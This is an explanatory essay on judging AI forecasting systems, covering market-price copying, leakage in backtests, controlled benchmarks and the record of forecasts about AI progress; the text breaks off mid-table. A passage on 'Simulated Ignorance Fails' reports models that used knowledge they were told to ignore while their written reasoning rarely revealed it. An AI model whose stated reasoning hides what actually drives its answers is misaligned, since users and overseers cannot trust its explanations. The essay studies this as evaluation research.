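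Few other systems improve on the market price. Dominus tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because about 13 would appear to beat the market by luck even if all 527 were only as good as it. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test is slightly harsher than that, because it uses the newer price from the due date, which none of them saw in the prompt. Measured against the older price, 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard, or 75%, did no better than copying it.

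Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to passing, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had named them before the test. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi, which the institute had named because it already topped the leaderboard. However, the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions.

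Seeing the market price greatly improves weaker systems' scores. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it. In one anonymous team's entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. A forecaster can reach the same figure independently, so this doesn't prove that the team copied the price. People used the price too. One superforecaster described a market price of 36% as "about right" in their notes.

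An analysis by a little-known firm, Vaticinus Research, supports the same conclusion. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covers 25 rounds of the benchmark and finds that leading models added almost no information to the price throughout the two years, while the superforecasters added much more in their one round.

If a busy market already covers a decision-maker's question, they can look up its price for free, and only a few systems can plausibly claim to forecast better. Most policy questions have no such market, and for those, scores from tests where systems could see market prices are a poor guide. FutureEval is a better guide because its bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, although they may still find markets on similar events.

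### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it would lose business if buyers believed the claim that language models forecast just as well. Even so, several of its objections to that claim are right.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that the institute compared constantly improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. "Largely alone" is a little too strong, since the superforecasters could read and comment on one another's forecasts. But they submitted forecasts only once, whereas in client work they discuss a question and revise their answers over weeks. In the original Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams beat individuals, so superforecasters working as a team would probably have scored higher, though nobody knows by how much.

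Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company says these are dataset questions, unlike the sparse-data problems its clients bring. This criticism applies to most public tests, and it matters most to someone whose question is unlike any in them.

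Several superforecasters pointed out, in comments that the company published in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the human forecasters had a single attempt while AI developers have had many. With hundreds of entries, the top one will usually rank first partly because of luck.

Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and says that nobody has explored whether the top systems also copy prices. Dominus's calculation a month later partly answers that question. Cassi may well start from the price, but it scores higher than it would by copying it. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as finding that its Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in spring 2026.

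Good Judgment's best outside evidence is a Financial Times test that compared how an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI did about as well as the market and, according to the AI's own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

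This fits the *ForecastBench* results, in which most systems add little to the market price. But the Fed sets rates only eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. The September example is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the market put the chance of a cut at 92%, it scored 0.0064 when the cut happened, while the superforecasters scored a perfect zero. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% barely improves the score if the cut happens, but gives the worst possible score, 1, if it doesn't.

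### How backtests mislead

The Financial Times ran its comparison as a backtest, with controls to stop the AI from using information from after the forecast date. Backtests give results in hours instead of months, so vendors are likely to offer them. But backtests can go wrong in several ways, nearly all of which make the forecaster look better than it is.

The choice of questions can give away answers. Suppose someone in 2021 had asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the question has already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions Halawi's team used had this flaw. They also examined Daily Oracle, the benchmark built from daily news, where even crude classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no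 questions right from clues in the wording. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions written from them tend to be oddly specific, such as whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Search is a bigger source of leakage. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another was an old article about the Electoral College that the search engine ranked highly only because of what happened later. A filter that checks the text of each page will miss the second kind of leak, because the page contains no information from after the cutoff.

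In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how often searches run after an event reveal its outcome. They recorded what search services returned while a set of questions was still open, then reran the same searches for 60 of the questions after the events, using the services' own date filters. The rerun results practically stated the outcome for 92% of the questions with Exa, 60% with Tavily and 43% with Serper. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the evidence recorded live and 0.080 with Exa's rerun results (lower is better). A vendor who reported the second score would seem to have a forecaster far better than any market.

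Even without search, a model may have learned the answers in training. Some developers simply tell it to ignore that knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models several hundred Metaculus questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models could have seen the answers, and the others resolved afterwards. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them.

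Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067 when all of them reasoned step by step), even though their written reasoning referred less often to anything after the permitted date. In 98.8% of cases it contained no such reference. A buyer therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's explanations.

Legitimate background knowledge might explain part of such a gap. A model knows more about the months near the end of its training data, so it should forecast them better even if it has memorised no answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, then compared each model's scores on earlier and later questions. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier ones, which a standard check would have flagged as cheating.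 Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores and outcomes alone cannot separate memory from legitimate knowledge, however many questions there are.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that avoids part of this difficulty. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two scored similarly on questions that neither could have seen. DeepSeek may have benefited from knowing more about late 2024 in general, as well as from remembering answers. Either way, it failed to follow the instruction to ignore everything after January 2023.

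Even a faint memory of the outcome helps a great deal. Suppose that a model would honestly give 40% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves it halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would give. Zhang and Stadie show that this holds in general. If leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome, it removes

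$$w(2-w)$$

of the squared error. The gain is also largest on surprising outcomes, where an honest forecaster would have done badly. Those are often the cases that a vendor puts in a presentation.

Backtests may still be useful if the tester checks whether the model saw the outcomes in training (leakage). The tester can look for a sudden jump in error at the date when training ended, since fading background knowledge should raise error only gradually. The tester can also run an older model that can't have seen any of the outcomes and check whether its scores change over time in the same way. Zhang and Stadie used such methods on leading models and found one clear sign of leakage. They found no significant leakage in five models that the standard check would have flagged.

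The date when training ended is uncertain. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the date for one version of GPT-4o. When asked normally, the model denied knowing of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the right date and place, though it may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. The release date is a safer cutoff, since a fixed model can't have learned about later events.

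### Two controlled benchmarks from late 2026

Researchers have responded by building tests that control what a forecaster can read. *ForecastGym* covers 150 prediction-market questions from September 2026. Tao and colleagues saved the results from four search services every two days while each question was open. They later gave the saved pages to five models without showing them the market price. None of the models beat the market, which scored 0.176 against 0.208 for the best model (lower is better). Without the saved pages, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

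Individual errors deserve as much attention as averages. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave events a probability of around 5%, they happened 38% of the time. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when its limits allowed at most 226. Every model read the limit, yet three of them gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market probability was 6%. Most of the large gaps, though, came from public facts missing from the saved pages. An AI judge with access to the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to these missing facts as to facts that the models had misread.

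Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, let the models do more of their own research. Their backtest poses 287 questions as if it were July 1, 2026. Models can search about 20 million news pages saved before that date, plus live web pages that a separate model screens for later information without knowing the question. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, six of the eight models scored close to the market on the Brier Index, from 1.8 points below it to 2.7 above. Without search, all eight scored below the market. Later information leaking through the live pages can't explain most of the benefit of search, because the saved pages alone provided about four fifths of it.

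Differences between the tests may explain why their results seem to conflict. The models in the second test were mostly stronger and could make up to 100 searches and page requests per question, and those that read more pages tended to gain more from search. The models in *ForecastGym* could use only what someone else had retrieved. So the amount of research a system does may matter as much as which model it uses. The samples are small, however, and 54 questions are too few to tell whether any model is better than the market.

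Although the models did well overall, the average model did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on 76 of the 287 questions, about a quarter, with or without search. Wang and colleagues traced some of these failures to models that trusted a specific rumour over a newer official statement. In others, the public consensus was wrong and search returned it. Accuracy varied widely by subject, from 49 on culture to 63 on health. Search helped little on geopolitics and lowered some models' scores, probably because the news before an event is full of commentary and rival predictions.

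### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They reason that chance decides much of what happens in politics and that skilled people are already near the limit of what anyone could predict, which leaves AI little room to do better.

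As of December 2026, the prediction still holds. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is well within the margin of error, and the Pros were still slightly ahead of the bots in the latest FutureEval season. The Cup comes closest to a counterexample, but it was a contest between individuals on about fifty questions covering many subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect parity if humans and models were approaching the same limit.

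The tests so far provide little evidence about geopolitical forecasting. In one set of 6,402 *ForecastBench* questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, half came from a database of armed conflict. Whether the number of clashes in a region will rise next month is a geopolitical question, but answering it is more like extending a data series than predicting an election. It is also unclear how close anyone is to the limit of what can be predicted. The superforecasters beat the market on their 57 questions, and the market beat the models in *ForecastGym*, so some events were more predictable than those models' forecasts suggested. Nobody has yet run a fair test, which would compare human teams, using their usual tools, with AI systems on several hundred political questions over more than one year.

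Even if language-model forecasters only match a superforecaster team, as predicted, they would still be worth using for the many questions on which nobody would have hired the team, because they cost cents and answer in minutes.

### What to ask of a vendor's record

The agency deciding whether to hire 20 specialists might hear a vendor claim that its forecaster is "at superforecaster level". The agency should ask to see live forecasts, with the time-stamped record held by a public tournament or another third party. It should also ask for every forecast, including those from versions the vendor has dropped. If a vendor tries 20 equally good versions on 99 questions as noisy as FutureEval's in spring 2026, and their errors are independent, the one that scores best will look about 3.4 points better than it is, which is more than the gap between the bot team and the Pros.

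If the vendor has only a backtest, the forecast dates should fall after the model's release, and the searches should run on pages saved at the time. The vendor should include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

A track record also needs far more questions than most vendors have. The spring FutureEval comparison used 99, and its margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take more than 800 questions. Questions that depend on the same event add less information, and forty about one election may be little more informative than a few.

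The agency also needs enough forecasts near its own threshold of 25%. Suppose the vendor has 300 resolved forecasts, but only 30 were close to 25%. If those 30 were perfectly calibrated, anywhere from 3 to 12 of the events could easily have happened. A true rate of 15% or 35% would often produce a count in the same range. Average scores could also mislead someone with a threshold of 5%, because Claude Sonnet 5's forecasts near 5% were badly wrong although its average score was only a little worse than the other models'.

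The record should also include a simple baseline on the same questions. Where there is no market price or useful base rate, this could be an ordinary language model with one search tool and a short prompt, like the bots that Metaculus enters in its own tournaments. One of these bots won the bot tournament in early 2025, but by spring 2026 Metaculus found only one in the top 20, so specialist systems now seem to have some advantage. If a vendor's system can't beat a bot like that, the agency could use the ordinary model directly instead of paying the vendor.

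Finally, the track record has to come from the version on sale, and changing the search provider can affect a system's performance more than changing the model. In *ForecastGym*, changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models in the main comparison were only 0.027 apart. Vendors constantly update their systems, and Cassi refined its own between January and July 2026. Before trusting a new version because of the old one's record, the agency can ask the vendor to run both side by side on live questions for a couple of months.

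The agency can also start its own track record. At Murphy's cost of about 60 cents a question, running 200 short-term questions about Congress would cost about $120 in computing, though a vendor would charge more and staff would need several days to write good questions. The agency could also answer the same questions using its own rule based on past bills. By the next hiring decision, it would know whether the model or the rule had done better on questions about Congress.

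## Checking whether the record carries over to questions about AI

The agency can build a track record on Congress because Congress votes often. A record on AI is harder to build because few of the events that matter have occurred and the technology keeps changing. A good general record may not help much, since *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability depends on what they are asked. Matching superforecasters is also weak evidence that a model can forecast AI well, because superforecasters have mostly expected too little progress in AI.

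### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups of superforecasters or experts. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions it also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' answers, which gave them a reason to forecast carefully about events decades away.

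By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about how well the best model would do by June 2025 on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models achieved (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, those three would have a Brier score of 0.50, twice the error of answering 50% each time.

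The superforecasters gave even lower probabilities than the experts. On the AI questions, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, a secondary source that misdescribes the study's method.

The forecasts were still good enough for Coefficient Giving's decision to invite proposals for harder benchmarks, because that decision only required them to get the direction of change right. A company deciding which month to have its safeguards ready would also have needed them to get the speed right.

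An earlier contest had a similar result. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that scores on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

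### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

More recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what several groups had expected with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly: what they expected within six months took between six and 18. (Eighteen months is three times as long as six, so "slightly" is generous.)

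Many of these forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most panellists expected models to reach an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Models reached that rate in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

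Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, expected faster AI progress than most members but still underestimated it. Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to include and mostly compared central estimates with outcomes. That is a rougher test than a Brier score, because even a perfect forecaster's median is too low half the time. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding of fast progress supports his own view. But he counts his own misses, and the FrontierMath error is too large to dismiss as a median that happened to be too low. The comparison also includes a case where caution proved right, since most forecasters expected no large effect on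 economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### A 5% forecast that came true

The seven Millennium Problems are famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. People solved one of them before AI could help. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the other six that year.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. AI researchers' forecasts had been even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than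 a thousand of them, in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

The wording of the question also matters. A question that resolved when someone collected the prize would still be open, because nobody has claimed the money and OpenAI has said it won't.

A 5% forecast that comes true has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. How much should it lower trust in the forecaster? Suppose a user had thought it 80% likely that the forecaster was calibrated on AI, and 20% likely that the events it put at 5% really happened 30% of the time. After one such event, the probability that the forecaster is calibrated falls to

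$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.30}=40\%.$$

That is a big fall for one event, but it assumes the user picked the question before knowing the answer. Alexander mentions this forecast because it failed. If a calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated events, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen, and someone will write about that one. To judge the forecaster, we'd need to see its other 5% forecasts about AI from the same summer.

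This is also one of the few cases where we know what language-model forecasters predicted about AI progress, and they did no better than the people. They may have relied on the same news and on published human forecasts.

### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

Not all forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast several AI measures for the end of that year in a survey by the website AI Digest. The table shows results from an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

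| Measure | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
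| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, forecasting months later, expected 32% by the end of 2026. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later forecast the benchmarks about as accurately, so a belief in fast progress doesn't explain the group's accuracy.

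The big error was in the revenue forecast. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and $6.4 billion would have been closer. But tripling $6.4 billion still gives only $19 billion, and actual revenue grew nearly fivefold.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to 75%, using data up to July 2026. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, however.

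The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall result depends on how they average them. Counting each prediction separately, rather than by category, gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. By November, one measure was ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI, and calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month figure is very uncertain.

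A forecaster can also predict a benchmark result correctly but misjudge what it implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmark trends suggest models can manage with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

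Part of the gap may come from the method, though it is hard to explain ratios that large by method alone. Naam estimated the benchmark figures from a general index of model ability rather than measuring them directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks were impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would sharply cut its measured task length. Even after generous allowance for these problems, someone deciding how soon AI will replace a team of researchers should be wary of predicting the date from benchmark results.

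### Capabilities, adoption, policy and harm

It helps to sort a forecaster's errors by the kind of AI question. Forecasters have most clearly underestimated capabilities, meaning what a model can do in a test.

Forecasts of AI adoption and its effects have a mixed record. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, while public concern grew more slowly than AI Digest's respondents expected. The pattern of errors has also changed over time. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A rule such as "double every forecast about AI" would have made most of those forecasts worse.

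Forecasters with the best records on AI capabilities lose much of their advantage on policy and politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, neither of which arrived as he described. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. Nardo argues that skill at extrapolating trends does not help predict how Democrats will come to think about AI risk.

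Language-model forecasters may have the opposite strengths. Their public records consist largely of forecasts on short-term questions about politics, business and conflict. The agency's question about a federal law is much closer to those questions than to one about a benchmark, so the tournament's AI results are only a weak reason to distrust a forecast about the bill. Those results still matter indirectly, because a sudden jump in capabilities could push Congress to act, and a forecaster that doesn't expect the jump will miss its effect on the vote.

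The record on harm mostly covers what AI could help someone do. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The question about persuasion had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk, which can happen when a question depends on a company's own categories. In a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most biosecurity experts expected AI to cross a certain threshold in 2030 or later, but it did so in early 2025. These results suggest that experts underestimate dangerous capabilities as well as harmless ones, but they don't test forecasts of an actual attack.

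### Why the forecasts were too low

One explanation is that forecasters used base rates from a slower period. Todd says he did this in early 2025. It was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace between the old and the new. This is a reasonable response when the trend may have changed, and the error should shrink as evidence comes in, as Todd reports his did. The superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest made the same error two years running, so some of them were probably also slow to update.

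A forecaster who does update can still fall behind if the pace of AI progress keeps rising. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design machine-learning experiments compared with human experts. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Over ten months, it would grow 1.6 times on the old trend and about 10 times on the new one. But the quality of the models' final results in the same tests doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of a break. Whether progress sped up in December 2025 therefore depends partly on which measure a forecaster uses.

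Distrust of trend lines is another likely cause. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch put the growth of spending on AI training at 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6–11% and the experts 6–20%. Over five years, spending would grow to about 1.6 times its starting level at 10% a year and to more than 10 times at 60%. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that this caution comes from questions that close within months. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for those questions, and forecasters who learn on them may apply it to longer ones.

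Extending a trend also takes judgment, as FrontierMath scores illustrate. Todd admits he treated a rise from 10% to 20% as ten points, when it is better seen as a doubling, like a rise from 2% to 4%. The log-odds scale used for recalibration works well here because it treats those two rises as nearly equal, and steady progress on it means smaller percentage-point gains near 100%. At the end of 2025, when the score was 40.7%, a forecaster could have extended the past year's progress on that scale for nine months. The best score a year earlier was 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3 model, or 2% without it. The forecast for September 2026 would have been 55% starting from 24%, or 91% starting from 2%, and the actual score was 94%. The two starting points were only weeks apart, and the chart doesn't show which one to use.

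Forecasters may have been unlucky, and some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a problem at all. The evidence is weaker than the number of missed questions suggests, because one strong new model raises many scores at once. The experts' probabilities for the tournament's three benchmarks imply a 2.3% chance of results that high on all three if the benchmarks were independent, but an unremarkable 21.4% if they were perfectly correlated. Even if we count Steinhardt's contest, the tournament and the past 18 months as three separate surprises, though the first two overlap, all three would go the same way by luck a quarter of the time.

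Luck is a better explanation for the direction of the forecasters' errors than for their size. Results repeatedly fell near or beyond the edge of what forecasters thought plausible, and even one such result should be rare. A bias on capability questions is therefore likely, at least for superforecasters, but its size is uncertain and it could disappear if forecasters learn or progress slows.

### Direct tests of language models

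No public test seems to have scored complete language-model forecasters, with search, on a large set of resolved questions about AI progress. Researchers have tested whether models can predict the results of AI experiments, a related but much narrower task.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of research ideas, such as two methods of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had worked better. Each model answered twice, with the ideas in a different order, and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would have scored 25% rather than 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 50%. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding papers, it scored 77%. On a subset of 45 pairs, the trained system scored 64.4% and the majority view of five experts scored 48.9%. That lead of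 seven pairs is promising but far from conclusive.

Newer models do better without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict how much each of 269 changes to a machine-learning program would raise or lower its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in the score changes. That share ranged from 39% on a task about identifying dog breeds to 94% on one about spotting toxic comments.

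Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When a change improved the score by two units (standard deviations), Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But anyone who starts from the largest outcomes and looks back will find predictions that seem timid, because a forecaster with incomplete information can't foresee every large effect. A user has only the prediction, and needs to know what tends to follow it. The slope of that relationship is the share of variation explained divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report:

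$$\frac{0.49}{0.61}\approx 0.80.$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one unit, the real improvement averaged about 0.8 units. The other four models also overestimated improvements slightly.

Lists of AI breakthroughs that nobody saw coming would make even a calibrated forecaster look too cautious, because they include only the surprises. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because the institute chose its questions before anyone knew the answers.

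The same problem affects part of the most pessimistic test. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into forecasting questions and found that all six models predicted dates that were on average 5 to 36 months too late. But the collection contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so the dates given by a forecaster who sensibly allowed for delays would also look too late. The yes-or-no results are harder to explain this way. The models were right 45–53% of the time, when always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The questions were extremely specific, such as whether a method would show a particular effect of certain opioid drugs in mice, and the newest model tested was GPT-5.4. The results are a reason for caution about forecasts of individual discoveries,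 but they are less informative about the general pace of AI.

Giving a model relevant data can improve its forecasts substantially. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could rank untried experiments by how well they would work. Across five research settings, adding records of past experiments raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with the records beat the strongest without them. An AI company with thousands of such records could therefore get much better forecasts about its own research than a regulator using the same model without them.

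Jaffe and Sherburn tested the same skill on 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of naively guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

This evidence shows skill at judging small experiments that finish within hours or days, but it shows very little about whether a forecaster can predict what the next generation of models will be able to do or when a company will automate its research. For those questions, a user should compare the forecaster's predictions with trend lines drawn from more than one starting point and ask the forecaster to explain any large difference.

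### Rejecting an unwelcome forecast

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander set aside the systems' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty because he thought they probably couldn't forecast that question well. His reason was that AI experts, including safety advocates, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had.

That reason would be good for a capability question, but it is weak for a treaty. The experts' advantage came mainly from predicting what models could do, and Nardo's review suggests that it shrinks on political questions. A treaty between rival powers is also the sort of event that usually doesn't happen, and a forecaster can see that without special knowledge of AI. Alexander has better reason to doubt forecasts of long-term and truly strange events, since the public tests contain few of them. That is a reason to be less sure of the 1% figure,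 but it doesn't provide an alternative.

He could have checked where he disagreed with the systems by asking them the question again, but telling them to assume much faster AI progress. If their answer rose from 1% to 10%, the disagreement would be mostly about the speed of AI, where his side has the better record. If it stayed near 1%, the disagreement would be about diplomacy, where his side has no such record.

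Someone who rejects a forecast should say what number they would use instead. Suppose Alexander thought the systems' odds were three times too low. Correcting for that would raise 1% to about 3% and 2.2% to about 6%. A drastic correction, multiplying the odds by ten, would give about 9% and 18%. Someone whose plans assume about 50% is relying on a belief about the treaty that the known faults of forecasters don't support.

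If the systems had forecast a more welcome 40%, the treaty's supporters might have quoted the number to donors instead of dismissing it as outside the systems' range. If they would have, they are using the objection to protect a belief they already held. The agency could avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of question it will trust the forecaster on, and keeping to that list whatever the answers are.

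The treaty question, as Alexander reports it, has no deadline, so nobody can ever score the 1% as wrong. He could ask both systems for the chance that American and Chinese officials will hold formal talks on monitoring data centres by June 2027, and write down his own estimate beside theirs. He would learn little from one such question, but a dozen over a year would begin to show whose judgment about AI diplomacy deserves more weight.

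## Asking what would happen if we acted

A forecaster could predict perfectly which treaties and laws will pass and still be no help in deciding which ones to support. A legislator voting on a safety law needs to know how much it would lower the risk of harm. That takes a causal forecast, which compares the probability of harm if someone brings the law about with the probability if nobody does. The track records of language-model forecasters consist almost entirely of plain forecasts of whether something will happen. A conditional forecast, the probability of harm given that we see the law pass, is not a reliable substitute for a causal one because it can make a useful law look harmful.

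### A safety law that looks harmful

In this invented example, there is a 30% chance that AI is in a dangerous state, with near-misses that alarm the public. Congress passes a safety law with probability 80% in the dangerous state and 20% otherwise. In the dangerous state, the chance of serious harm is 50% without the law and 30% with it. In the safer state, it is 5% without the law and 3% with it. The law cuts the risk by two fifths in both states. The table shows what happens in 1,000 possible futures.

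| State of AI | Law | Futures | Futures with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Passed | 240 | 72 |
| Dangerous | Not passed | 60 | 30 |
| Not dangerous | Passed | 140 | 4.2 |
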